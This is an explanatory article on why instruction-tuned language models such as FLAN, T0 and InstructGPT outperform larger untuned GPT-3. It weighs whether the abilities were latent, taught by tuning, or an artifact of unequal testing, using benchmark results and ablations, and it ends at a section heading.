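# Instruction-tuned small language models that outperform much larger untuned ones

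## Base models, instruction tuning and the question of latent ability

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous body of writing, which takes most of the computing power, and then train it further in later stages on material that demonstrates how they want it to behave. Instruction tuning is one of these later stages. In 2021 and 2022, three projects (Google's FLAN, the BigScience collaboration's T0 and OpenAI's InstructGPT) produced instruction-tuned models that matched or beat GPT-3, an untuned model with more parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training). In the most extreme case, GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many. The reason for these results is still disputed. The models may have had the relevant abilities before tuning, tuning may have supplied them, or the comparison may have been unfair.

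### What a base model does with an instruction

A base model has only been pretrained. GPT-3 is the standard example. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained it on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them from web pages and the rest from books and Wikipedia. At each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its 175 billion parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. To generate text with the trained model, a user supplies an opening, called the prompt, and the software picks one token at a time according to those probabilities.

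Pretraining does not mark some sentences as requests and others as replies. A base model treats an instruction as the start of a document, and its continuation depends on the sort of document in which such a sentence tends to occur. *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (Kahn, 2022) reports an example from Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI. If a user asks GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it may well return a request to explain climate change to a six-year-old, then another about the big bang. This is a sensible guess about the rest of a web page, since lists of writing exercises follow that pattern.

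*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes outputs of this kind from GPT-3, for prompts chosen to illustrate the problem. When asked in French for a story about a time-traveling frog, GPT-3 produced three more story requests. When asked about the purpose of a list in a piece of code, it produced four multiple-choice options. Yet GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time, and Ouyang and colleagues found that it could perform such tasks with more careful prompting. The wrong kind of continuation therefore doesn't show that the model is unable to do the task.

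### Worked examples in the prompt, and in training

One remedy is to make the prompt look like a document in which answers follow questions. Brown and colleagues call a test zero-shot when the prompt contains only an instruction, and few-shot when it also contains solved examples, typically 10 to 100. The model's parameters stay fixed in both cases. The researchers say zero-shot testing is sometimes "unfairly hard" even for people. For example, someone told to make a table of world records for the 200-meter dash cannot know which columns to include.

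The number of examples in the prompt can change a score drastically. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 14.4 percent zero-shot, 25.3 percent with one example and 41.5 percent few-shot. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, few-shot prompting raised accuracy from 76.2 to 86.4 percent, although a single example lowered it to 72.5 percent. The reason for the few-shot gain is fairly clear. Nothing in a zero-shot prompt indicates that the passage ends after one more word, so a base model spreads probability over words that could begin longer continuations. Several fill-in-the-blank examples show that only one word is needed. The zero-shot scores therefore understated what the model could do with the same parameters. These results don't establish whether the examples only identify a familiar task or let the model learn a new one from the prompt,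 and Brown and colleagues chose their terms to leave that question open.

Researchers still give base models extra help in the prompt. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), base models get three worked examples before the test question because they do not reliably follow zero-shot instructions.

Instruction tuning trains the model on examples, which changes its parameters. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) defines it as further training on a collection of datasets described via instructions. One training item might pair "Please translate this sentence to French: 'The dog runs.'" with "Le chien court." The hope is that a model trained on enough varied tasks will also carry out instructions for tasks outside the collection.

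Researchers test that hope on held-out tasks, which are types of task they keep out of the tuning data. Wei and colleagues sort datasets into clusters by task type and count a dataset as unseen only if tuning included nothing from its cluster. A model tested on entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) has therefore had no entailment data in its tuning. This rule depends on how well the clusters separate different tasks. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), who introduced T0 in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, concede that the boundaries between tasks are fuzzy. They held out entailment, and they also held out sentence completion, partly because it may be too similar to entailment.

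### How a model that does not answer can still get a score

Many benchmarks do not require the model to write an answer. In rank classification, researchers list the permitted options, compute the probability the model gives to each, and count the most probable as its answer.

Suppose a base model is given a favorable film review followed by the question "Is this review positive?" It assigns a probability of 0.03 to "yes" and 0.02 to "no", and spreads the other 0.95 over continuations such as a second question. Rank classification records "yes", which is correct, although the model would rarely begin with "yes" if left to write freely. Now suppose that half of the 0.03 goes to "certainly" instead. The total probability of a positive answer is unchanged, but "yes" has fallen to 0.015, so the recorded answer becomes "no". Wei and colleagues point out this flaw, and they add the list of options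 to each classification question so that the prompt includes the permitted wordings.

The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer answer options tend to score lower. Brown and colleagues usually correct for length but Sanh and colleagues do not, so the two methods could select different answers from the same probabilities.

When comparing tuned and untuned models, the scoring method determines how much a base model is penalized for continuing the prompt instead of answering. Human raters who read free text from InstructGPT and GPT-3 see every failure to answer. Rank classification hides most of these failures because it selects the answer option to which the model assigns the highest probability. A tuned model's lead on a benchmark scored this way therefore needs further explanation, even if only that the wording of the prompt shifted the probabilities.

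### Latent, taught, or unequally tested

When a small tuned model beats a large untuned one, one explanation is that the ability was latent. The small model had it after pretraining but did not show it under ordinary prompting, and tuning elicited it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) takes this view of InstructGPT, suggesting that the process "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had. The argument is that tuning used little computing compared with pretraining, seemingly too little to teach the model much. For the 175-billion-parameter model, pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations per second). The supervised stage took 4.9, or about 0.13 percent of that, and the version trained with reinforcement learning took 60, or about 1.6 percent.

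Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, show how so slight an intervention could have a large effect. Reinforcement learning of InstructGPT's kind raises a reward while penalizing departures from a reference model. With the base model as that reference, the ideal solution gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ the probability

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;p_0(y\mid x)\;e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

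where $p_0$ is the base model's probability, $R$ the reward, $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Imagine a base model that answers a request once in 100 attempts and otherwise continues it with more requests. If answers earn $6\beta$ more reward than continuations, training multiplies the odds of an answer by $e^6$, or about 403. Odds of 1 to 99 become roughly 4 to 1, and the model now answers 80 percent of the time. Every one of those answers was already within its range. Where $p_0$ is zero, no finite reward helps, and Li and Liu place the boundary of elicitation there, or in practice where the base model would not produce the response within any realistic number of attempts.

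The formula shows that elicitation can produce dramatic-looking gains, but tuning data can also teach, so gains in a given case may not come from elicitation. Li and Liu note that demonstrations may contain behavior that the base model would never have produced. A small training budget doesn't rule out teaching either. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) show that in toy models a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about the rule behind the data. Others had proposed that base models learn tasks as a by-product of predicting text. With T0, Sanh and colleagues asked whether a model could be taught the same generalization directly, through explicit training on many tasks. They also suspected that pretraining already includes some of this teaching, since the web contains pages of trivia questions with their answers.

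Another possible explanation is that the comparison was unequal. Only one of the models had been trained on instructions, the tuning tasks may have resembled the benchmark, and the prompt may have suited one model better. These inequalities need not all favor the small model. For example, Sanh and colleagues report T0's median score over many wordings of each task, while the GPT-3 figures beside it come from one wording per dataset, and a wording that researchers have picked carefully will often do better than the median.

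A real result could mix all of this, with some of the gain elicited, some taught and some owed to the test.

### Why the headline comparison cannot decide

The scores below are invented. Each row shows scores we might see if one reading were true, and the last column gives the small untuned model's score when it is retested with worked examples in its prompt.

| True reading | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Large, untuned | Large, tuned | Small, untuned, with examples |
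|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | 35 | 60 | 50 | 80 | 58 |
| Taught | 35 | 60 | 50 | 80 | 36 |
| Unequal test | 57 | 60 | 50 | 80 | 58 |

In every row, the small tuned model scores 60 and the large untuned one scores 50, so those two scores alone are not enough to tell the cases apart. In the "unequal test" case, tuning added only three points to the small model, and its lead came from a prompt that suited it but not the large model.

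Comparing scores before and after tuning reveals that case, but it can't distinguish "latent" from "taught", where all four models score the same and only the retest differs. Donoway and colleagues make the more general point that a latent ability may be indistinguishable from an absent one if only demonstrated behavior is compared.

The large tuned model's score of 80 is relevant to whether tuning can substitute for size. With the same tuning, the large model still scores 20 points higher than the small one. If both had scored 60, size would have made no difference after tuning.

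### Comparisons that could decide

The FLAN and T0 projects both tested the same model before and after tuning, which holds pretraining fixed, but they prompted the untuned model differently. Sanh and colleagues gave T0's base model the same prompts as T0. This isolates the effect of tuning, but the base model may not treat those prompts as instructions. Wei and colleagues gave FLAN's base model the prompts written for GPT-3, because they considered it unsuited to natural instructions. This is a more favorable test for the base model, but it changes the prompt and the parameters together.

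If the small and large models get the same instruction tuning, neither has the advantage of being the only one tuned. But the comparison still doesn't show whether tuning elicited an ability both models already had or taught it to them.

To find out whether a base model already has an ability, researchers have to elicit it without tuning, for example with better prompts. This also tests the superficial alignment hypothesis, the strong claim that later training mostly selects a style of answering. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* provides a small example, in which models wrote lists of 20 values meant to follow a given probability distribution. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 a complete mismatch, the tuned model came within 0.10 of the target on all five tasks. The base model, given one worked example, came within 0.10 on three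 and stayed below 0.20 on the other two. On these tasks, the base model already had most of the ability, and tuning improved it.

Researchers can also let the base model try a problem many times. If it succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that succeeds 2 percent of the time has an 87 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, so a problem it usually fails may still be within its ability. The method misleads when there are few possible answers, because blind guessing on a yes-or-no question has a 97 percent chance of finding the right one within five tries. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, warns of such accidental successes and recommends checking the reasoning in a sample of the correct answers.

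These tests are better at confirming a latent ability than at ruling one out, because a base model that fails may have had the wrong prompt or too few attempts. Some models can also perform each step of a solution but hardly ever combine the steps, which Qu calls being composition-limited. In experiments on artificial tasks with three small models, some models that could reliably execute every step gained nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution that could earn a reward. A modest amount of training on combined steps allowed them to start improving. In such a model, the ability is partly latent and partly taught.

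The question of latent ability matters for judging whether AI progress comes in jumps. Brown and colleagues found that prediction error falls smoothly as pretraining compute grows, but a latent ability can build up unnoticed during that growth and then appear suddenly when someone finds the right tuning. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes roughly continuous progress, but allows that including post-training improvements might reveal larger jumps. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated that matching InstructGPT's gain in following instructions through pretraining alone would have taken more than 3,900 times the compute, although InstructGPT showed no gain on many language benchmarks.

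## FLAN: a 137-billion-parameter model tuned on tasks described in words

Wei and colleagues built FLAN (Finetuned Language Net) from LaMDA-PT, a base model with the same general design as GPT-3. LaMDA-PT's pretraining text, a mix of web pages, dialog and Wikipedia, was almost five times the size of GPT-3's corpus.

FLAN has 137 billion parameters, only about a fifth fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion. Its wins over GPT-3 are therefore weak evidence that tuning lets small models beat large ones. The experiments are more useful as evidence about tuning itself, because the researchers tested the same base model before and after tuning, removed parts of the method one at a time, and repeated the tuning on smaller models.

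### Turning 62 datasets into instructions

Writing thousands of new tasks would have taken a lot of work, so Wei and colleagues rephrased 62 public datasets. They sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation, summarization, sentiment analysis and entailment. For each dataset they wrote ten templates, which are instructions with gaps for the data. Up to three of the ten reverse the task. With film reviews, for example, the model normally has to judge whether a review is positive, but with a reversed template it has to write a negative review.

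Some datasets had over ten million examples and one had only 250. To stop the largest from dominating, the researchers used at most 30,000 examples from each and drew from dataset $i$, with $n_i$ examples, at the rate

$$w_i=\frac{\min(n_i,\,3000)}{\sum_j \min(n_j,\,3000)}.$$

Under this rule, a dataset with 30,000 examples supplies 12 times as many training items as the one with 250. Sampling strictly in proportion to size would have made it 120 times as many.

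Bosma and Wei (2021), in *Introducing FLAN*, compare tuning to dessert after the main course of pretraining. Tuning ran for 30,000 steps, less than 2 percent as many as pretraining.

"FLAN" is a set of models. The researchers tuned a separate copy of LaMDA-PT for each cluster they wanted to test, leaving that whole cluster out of the tuning data. For the entailment tests, they also left out paraphrase data, since judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is so close to judging whether one follows from the other.

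### The same question in two formats

LaMDA-PT could barely follow FLAN's instructions before tuning. When asked to translate "The dog runs" into French, it continued in English about the dog running after a cat. It scored near zero on most tasks that required writing. The researchers instead gave it GPT-3's prompts, which look more like ordinary documents.

Here is an invented entailment item in the GPT-3 format:

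```
The museum closed at five and Ana arrived at six.
question: Ana arrived before closing time. true, false, or neither?
answer:
```

And here it is as a FLAN instruction:

```
Premise: The museum closed at five and Ana arrived at six.
Hypothesis: Ana arrived before closing time.
Does the premise entail the hypothesis?
OPTIONS:
- yes
- it's impossible to say
- no
```

Translation and open questions have no OPTIONS list. For this item the list makes little difference to the comparison, since the GPT-3 prompt also names the three possible answers. It matters more for multiple-choice questions, such as a science question about which season the Northern Hemisphere has when it tilts toward the Sun. FLAN's prompt lists all four seasons. GPT-3's prompt contains only the question, and rank classification then picks the most probable season. Only FLAN can compare the candidates with one another,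 which makes the task easier for reasons unrelated to tuning.

### Scores against GPT-3

The table shows selected results from the appendix of the paper's conference version, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2022). Most are percentages of correct answers. The translation scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. "FLAN, average" is the mean over all the templates for a dataset. "FLAN, best" is the test score of the template that did best on a small development set, typically 200 labeled examples separate from the test set.

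| Dataset | Base, zero-shot | Base, few-shot | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | FLAN, average | FLAN, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI R1 (entailment) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 34.6 | 36.8 | 47.7 | 46.4 |
| CB (entailment) | 42.9 | 34.4 | 46.4 | 82.1 | 64.1 | 83.9 |
| RTE (entailment) | 73.3 | 70.8 | 63.5 | 72.9 | 78.3 | 84.1 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 81.0 | 80.0 | 60.5 | 77.5 | 80.2 | 82.9 |
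| OpenbookQA (science, multiple choice) | 41.8 | 50.6 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 77.4 | 78.4 |
| ARC-challenge (science, multiple choice) | 42.0 | 49.4 | 51.4 | 51.5 | 61.7 | 63.1 |
| Natural Questions (facts, free answer) | 3.2 | 22.1 | 14.6 | 29.9 | 18.6 | 20.7 |
| TriviaQA (facts, free answer) | 21.9 | 63.3 | 64.3 | 71.2 | 66.5 | 68.1 |
| French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 21.2 | 39.2 | 35.5 | 35.9 |
| Romanian to English | 9.7 | 37.5 | 19.9 | 39.5 | 36.8 | 37.3 |

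With the best template, FLAN beats zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, ties on one and loses on four. The paper reports that FLAN beats few-shot GPT-3 on 10 datasets. Its final tables show 10 wins when scores are averaged across templates and 12 with the best template.

FLAN keeps 19 of its 20 wins over zero-shot GPT-3 when scores are averaged over templates, so that result doesn't depend on choosing a favorable wording. The comparison with few-shot GPT-3 depends more on the template. On CB, FLAN's average is 18 points below few-shot GPT-3, and only the selected template puts it ahead. CB scores have a standard deviation of 14.7 points across templates, and the test has just 56 items, so a single answer changes the score by almost two points. Selection doesn't always help, since on ANLI R1 the template that scored best on the development set did slightly worse on the test set than the average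 template.

Some of FLAN's lead over GPT-3 existed before tuning. Its base model, LaMDA-PT, beat zero-shot GPT-3 on six of the 25 datasets using GPT-3's own prompts. The clearest case is BoolQ, where LaMDA-PT scored 81.0 and GPT-3 scored 60.5. FLAN averaged 80.2 on BoolQ, so tuning contributed nothing to its lead of about 20 points. On the other 14 datasets that FLAN won, LaMDA-PT trailed GPT-3, and either tuning or the change of prompt that came with it put FLAN ahead.

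### More kinds of task, and no instructions

To see whether variety matters, Wei and colleagues held out three clusters at once: entailment, commonsense reasoning and closed-book questions, which a model must answer without a passage to consult. They tuned on one other cluster, then two, and so on up to seven. The average score on the held-out clusters went up with every addition except sentiment analysis, and it was still rising at seven. They added the clusters from largest to smallest, so the experiment can't show which helped most.

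A related test kept all seven clusters and varied their contents. Using up to four datasets per cluster instead of one improved held-out performance by almost 10 percent on average. Using ten templates per dataset instead of one made hardly any difference. This surprised the researchers, who had written ten so that the model wouldn't overfit to a particular wording.

The gains from adding more task clusters suggest that FLAN learned more than just that a question calls for an answer, since one cluster would presumably have been enough to teach that. It may have learned to match descriptions to tasks it could already do, or it may have picked up skills from the datasets that carried over to new tasks, but this experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

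The second ablation removed the instructions from the tuning data. In one version, the model trained on bare inputs and outputs, so "The dog runs." was followed directly by its French translation. In another, each input began with the name of the task and dataset. FLAN averaged 55.2 across four held-out clusters, compared with 46.6 for the model tuned with task and dataset names and 37.3 for the model tuned on bare inputs and outputs.

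LaMDA-PT's zero-shot scores on the same datasets average about 38.5, so tuning on the inputs and answers alone left performance roughly unchanged. This is evidence against the idea that FLAN improved simply by practicing on many language tasks. However, a model tuned without instructions may have gained skills that don't appear when the test uses instructions. The researchers partly checked for this by also testing the dataset-name model with dataset names in the prompt, to match the format used in tuning. Its score barely changed, from 46.6 to 47.0, and even the 47.0 depends partly on an unusually good result on CB's 56 items.

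### Tuning made the smaller models worse

The third ablation bears most directly on small models. Wei and colleagues applied the same tuning to versions of the base model with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. All five improved by a wide margin on tasks included in the tuning data. On held-out tasks, the two largest improved substantially, but the three smallest did worse than before tuning.

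In FLAN's experiments, instruction tuning widened the gap between small and large models on new tasks rather than making small models competitive with large ones.

The researchers suggested that learning the roughly 40 tasks in the tuning mixture may have used up an 8-billion-parameter model's capacity, while a larger model had room left to learn to follow instructions in general. They did not test this explanation. It now looks doubtful as a general rule, since *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* reports gains for a 3-billion-parameter T0, and Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, found that all but the smallest of their T5 models kept improving on held-out tasks as the mixture grew to more than 1,800 tasks.

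The drop is also hard to reconcile with a simple version of the latent reading. If tuning only brought out abilities a model already had, a model without them should have scored the same after tuning. Either tuning damaged something, or the small models did better with GPT-3's prompts than with instructions. Because the prompt and the parameters changed together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

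### Where the test already looks like ordinary text

Even at full size, tuning didn't help on every task. FLAN's average score was higher than its base model's on only three of seven datasets that test common sense or coreference (working out what a word such as "she" refers to).

| Dataset | Base, zero-shot | FLAN, average | Change | OPTIONS list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze | 79.5 | 92.2 | +12.7 | yes |
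| COPA | 90.0 | 90.6 | +0.6 | yes |
| PIQA | 80.3 | 80.9 | +0.6 | no |
| WSC273 | 81.0 | 80.8 | −0.2 | no |
| HellaSwag | 57.0 | 56.4 | −0.6 | no |
| Winogrande | 68.3 | 67.3 | −1.0 | no |
| ReCoRD | 87.8 | 67.8 | −20.0 | no |

Two of the three wins are tiny. COPA has 100 test items, so FLAN's advantage there is less than one question.

Wei and colleagues attribute the result to the form of the tests. In HellaSwag, the model is given the start of a paragraph and must choose which of four endings comes next. An instruction is redundant here because pretraining already taught the base model to continue text. The same is true of the other datasets in the table that have no OPTIONS list.

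This fits the latent reading, in which tuning mostly makes existing abilities available on request. If that reading is right, the gains should be large where the base model misreads the request and close to zero where there is no request to misread. If tuning had given the model more common sense, these scores should have risen along with the others. HellaSwag scores had room to improve, since GPT-3 scored 78.9 without any examples.

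The answer lists could instead explain this pattern. Wei and colleagues left the options out for five of these datasets because showing them hurt FLAN's performance, and FLAN gained no more than 0.6 points on any of the five. StoryCloze kept its list and is the only dataset with a large gain, even though choosing the last sentence of a story seems as much like continuing a text as HellaSwag does. Perhaps FLAN does well on StoryCloze because it can compare the two endings. COPA also kept its list and gained only 0.6 points, but the base model was already at 90 percent there, which left little room for improvement. Giving LaMDA-PT the same lists would test this explanation directly, but the paper doesn't include that test.

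It's also possible that tuning does teach, but the tuning data contained little about common sense. The researchers had held out the commonsense cluster, and practice at summarizing news or translating German may not transfer to it.

FLAN lost 20 points on ReCoRD, where the model must fill in a missing name in a news story. Neither the idea that tuning brings out latent abilities nor a lack of relevant tuning tasks explains this drop. Tuning or the new prompts made an ability the model already had harder to use.

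### Worked examples as a substitute for tuning

The few-shot scores of the base model, LaMDA-PT, are a better test of whether its abilities were already latent, because they show what it could do before tuning when given a few worked examples in the prompt.

In translation, a few examples closed nearly all of the base model's gap with zero-shot FLAN. The base model's French-to-English score rose from 7.2 to 34.7, against FLAN's average of 35.5, and it slightly beat FLAN from Romanian to English. Each model won three of the six translation tests. Examples also closed the gap in turning structured data into sentences. On WebNLG, where the score measures how many words the output shares with a reference text, the base model scored 13.9 zero-shot and FLAN scored 50.6. Tuning added almost nothing once both models had examples. The base model scored 68.3 with three examples and FLAN scored 68.5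 with ten.

Translation and data description tasks have no OPTIONS list, so the lists can't explain FLAN's zero-shot gains on them. LaMDA-PT could already do both, and tuning meant users didn't have to write examples.

On multiple-choice questions, examples close only part of the gap between the base model and FLAN. They raise the base model's score from 41.8 to 50.6 on OpenbookQA, where FLAN scores 77.4, and from 42.0 to 49.4 on ARC-challenge, where FLAN scores 61.7. Tuning may have taught the model something, the examples may have been a poor way to draw out an ability it already had, or the lists of possible answers in FLAN's prompts may explain much of the difference. The lists are less likely to explain FLAN's lead on entailment, because GPT-3's prompts for that task also name the possible answers. Examples did not improve the base model's score on ANLI R1, and FLAN was still about eight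 points ahead. There is also a large gap on SQuAD v1, which has no list of answers and requires a free-text answer from a passage. FLAN scored 79.5 on it, and the base model with examples scored 50.2.

Wei and colleagues also tested both models with prompt tuning, a stronger form of prompting that keeps the model's parameters fixed and trains a short string of artificial tokens (ten, in this case) to place before each question. They used eight datasets, again making sure that FLAN had not been instruction-tuned on anything from the same cluster. FLAN scored higher on all eight.

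With only 32 training examples, the gaps were large. On RTE, FLAN scored 83.0 and the base model, LaMDA-PT, scored 52.4. But LaMDA-PT had scored 73.3 on RTE with an ordinary prompt and no training, so the 32-example version failed to bring out what it could do. The results with full training sets are more trustworthy, and they show a smaller gap on RTE, where FLAN scored 91.7 and the base model 82.0. On BoolQ the scores were 86.3 and 82.8. The largest gap was on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The base model scored 54.9 percent, barely better than guessing, and FLAN scored 74.0. This is the paper's best evidence that instruction tuning added an ability that prompting couldn't bring out in the base model, although ten trained tokens may have been too few to do so.

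## T0: an 11-billion-parameter model against GPT-3

T0 has 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth of GPT-3's 175 billion. FLAN was almost as large as GPT-3, so T0 is a much better test of whether a small tuned model can beat a large untuned one. BigScience, a year-long open collaboration of about 600 researchers, developed T0.

### Practice hidden in ordinary text

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* starts from a theory about why base models can do tasks zero-shot at all. Radford and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a model learns tasks implicitly by predicting text. For example, to predict the replies on a web forum, it has to learn how people answer questions. Training on enough varied text would then amount to training on many tasks at once. Sanh and colleagues doubt that all of this learning is implicit, since pages of trivia questions and answers are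 explicit training data for question answering.

If such practice is the source of zero-shot ability, pretraining is an inefficient way to get it, because the useful passages are scattered through a huge amount of other text. Explicit training on many tasks should produce the same ability in a smaller model, and T0 tests that prediction. Success would fit the theory but not prove it, because explicit training could work even if base models get their zero-shot ability in some other way.

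The theory also makes latent abilities harder to distinguish from taught ones, since the model may have learned a latent ability earlier from web pages. The important question for T0 is whether it learned to do the held-out tasks before or during tuning.

### From T5 to T0

The researchers started from Google's T5, which has an encoder that reads the whole input at once and a decoder that writes the output. GPT-3 has only a decoder, which processes each token using just the tokens before it. Unlike GPT-3, T5 was trained to fill gaps in about a trillion tokens of web text. Given "The ferry leaves ___ noon and ___ at two", it might have to supply "at" and "returns".

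This training doesn't include writing full replies, so Sanh and colleagues used a version of the model that had been trained on another 100 billion tokens of ordinary text prediction. They call it T5+LM, and it is the untuned model in their comparisons.

The instructions came from an open call to researchers, which drew 36 contributors from 24 institutions. At the time of the paper, the resulting Public Pool of Prompts held 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. Each prompt had to be grammatical and clear to a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task, but contributors could otherwise write what they liked. For a dataset of paired questions from Quora, one contributor wrote as a site administrator who wants to know whether two posts are duplicates and can be merged.

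The researchers tuned T0 on 39 datasets covering eight types of task, including summarization, sentiment analysis, paraphrase and several kinds of question answering. They held out four other types: entailment, coreference, sentence completion and word sense disambiguation (deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences). They also left out every dataset that Brown and colleagues had used to test GPT-3. They could test a single model on all four held-out types, whereas FLAN needed a separately tuned copy for each cluster.

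### Scores on the held-out tasks

The table shows percentages of correct answers. The T5+LM and T0 figures are medians over all the prompts for a dataset, and the GPT-3 figures come from one prompt per dataset. The few-shot figure for WiC is from the official test set.

| Dataset | T5+LM, 11B | T0, 3B | T0, 11B | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI R1 (entailment) | 32.9 | 33.7 | 44.7 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
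| ANLI R2 (entailment) | 32.9 | 33.4 | 39.4 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| ANLI R3 (entailment) | 33.8 | 33.3 | 42.4 | 34.5 | 40.2 |
| CB (entailment) | 33.9 | 50.0 | 78.6 | 46.4 | 82.1 |
| RTE (entailment) | 51.8 | 64.1 | 81.2 | 63.5 | 72.9 |
| WSC (coreference) | 57.7 | 64.4 | 64.4 | 65.4 | 75.0 |
| Winogrande (coreference) | 50.7 | 50.5 | 60.5 | 70.2 | 77.7 |
| COPA (completion) | 55.0 | 74.9 | 90.8 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
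| StoryCloze (completion) | 48.9 | 85.1 | 94.7 | 83.2 | 87.7 |
| HellaSwag (completion) | 27.7 | 27.5 | 33.7 | 78.9 | 79.3 |
| WiC (word sense) | 50.2 | 50.4 | 57.2 | 0.0 | 49.4 |

Sanh and colleagues report that T0 matches or beats zero-shot GPT-3 on nine of the 11 datasets, losing only on Winogrande and HellaSwag. On two of the nine, WSC and COPA, the models nearly tie, with T0 behind by about one question at most. A third, WiC, hardly counts because GPT-3 scored zero on a test where guessing gets half the answers right, so the prompt or the scoring must have failed. That leaves six clear wins, five of them on entailment. T0 also beats GPT-3's few-shot score on six datasets, even though T0 was given no examples.

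Before tuning, the same model, T5+LM, scored close to chance on almost every dataset. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) calculate in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* that guessing would average 41.7 percent on these datasets. T5+LM averages 43.2 percent and T0 62.5 percent. FLAN's base model beat GPT-3 on several datasets before tuning, but T5+LM beat it only on WiC, where GPT-3 scored zero.

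Sanh and colleagues also tested T0 on 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of difficult and unusual tests for language models. T0 averaged 46.6 and T5+LM averaged 36.0. The gain was large on a task about deducing the order of a set of objects (31.0 to 55.4) but small on one about telling true statements from common misconceptions (51.6 to 52.5). Two other versions, T0+ and T0++, were tuned on more datasets, and T0++ averaged 49.3. On 13 of the 14 tasks, at least one of the three versions beat all of Google's untuned comparison models, the largest of which was about six times T0's size. Taking the best of three gives T0 a slight advantage in this comparison.

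More prompts per dataset helped T0, although extra templates had made hardly any difference to FLAN. T0's average on the 11 held-out datasets was 57.3 with one prompt per training dataset, 60.0 with 5.7, and 62.5 with the full set of about eight, which includes altered tasks such as writing a question to fit a given answer. One prompt per dataset was enough for almost three quarters of the gain over T5+LM. About half of the further gain from adding prompts comes from the tiny CB test.

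Adding datasets had a less consistent effect. In Sanh and colleagues' full results, the medians fell on three of the five entailment datasets when the mixture grew from 39 datasets to 49, including a drop from 81.2 to 65.0 on RTE. They write, however, that all five medians rose. All five were higher with 55 datasets than with 39.

### How wording hides an ability

Sanh and colleagues tested how much GPT-3 depends on wording by running it on the ten RTE prompts they had used for T0. They used OpenAI's public interface and could not be sure that it served exactly the model in the GPT-3 paper. On one of the ten, Brown and colleagues' own prompt, GPT-3 scored 58.8 percent instead of the published 63.5. It scored near chance on the other nine, with a median of 53.0 percent, and the middle half of those scores spanned only 1.3 points.

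T0's lead on RTE therefore depends on how one measures GPT-3. T0's median of 81.2 is 28 points above GPT-3's median on those nine prompts, 18 above its published zero-shot score and 8 above its few-shot score. Only the 8-point gap is much evidence of which model is better at judging entailment, and better examples in GPT-3's prompt might shrink it further. The larger gaps mostly reflect how well each model handles an unfamiliar instruction, which is a different ability, though one that matters a lot to users.

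Wang and colleagues found the same problem more widely. Brown and colleagues had hand-tuned their document-like prompts to maximize GPT-3's performance. On every task covered by both sets of prompts, a GPT-3-style prompt outperformed the average T0 prompt for every model Wang and colleagues tested. The difference was largest for untuned decoder-only models like GPT-3.

GPT-3 scores 72.9 on entailment when given examples, but near chance under nine of these ten prompts. T0's base model, T5+LM, also scored near chance under these prompts, so its score doesn't show that it couldn't judge entailment. Sanh and colleagues report no few-shot scores for T5+LM, though such scores revealed a good deal about FLAN's base model.

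T5+LM's scores may be an especially poor measure of what it learned in pretraining. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, it scored 6.2 percent without any instruction, while a GPT-3 model of similar size scored 72.5 percent. GPT-3 had an unfair advantage because its pretraining text included many of the test passages. Even so, 6.2 percent is very low for a model that has processed over a trillion tokens. A likely reason is that T5 was trained mostly to fill gaps in text rather than continue it.

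T0 did worse on HellaSwag when it was given instructions, even though it had been tuned to follow them. Its median score with instructions was 33.65 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Wei and colleagues had argued that instructions are redundant when the task is simply to continue a text, so Sanh and colleagues removed them and ran the test again. The median rose to 57.93 percent, about the same as FLAN's score. Since the parameters hadn't changed, the instructions must have hidden an ability T0 already had, lowering its median by 24 points.

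Without instructions, T0 still scores 21 points below GPT-3 on HellaSwag, so much of that gap is probably a real difference in ability. On Winogrande, T0's other loss, removing the instructions made little difference. The HellaSwag result also doesn't show where T0's ability came from. T5+LM's score without instructions would help settle that, but the researchers don't report one.

### Whether tuning helps small models

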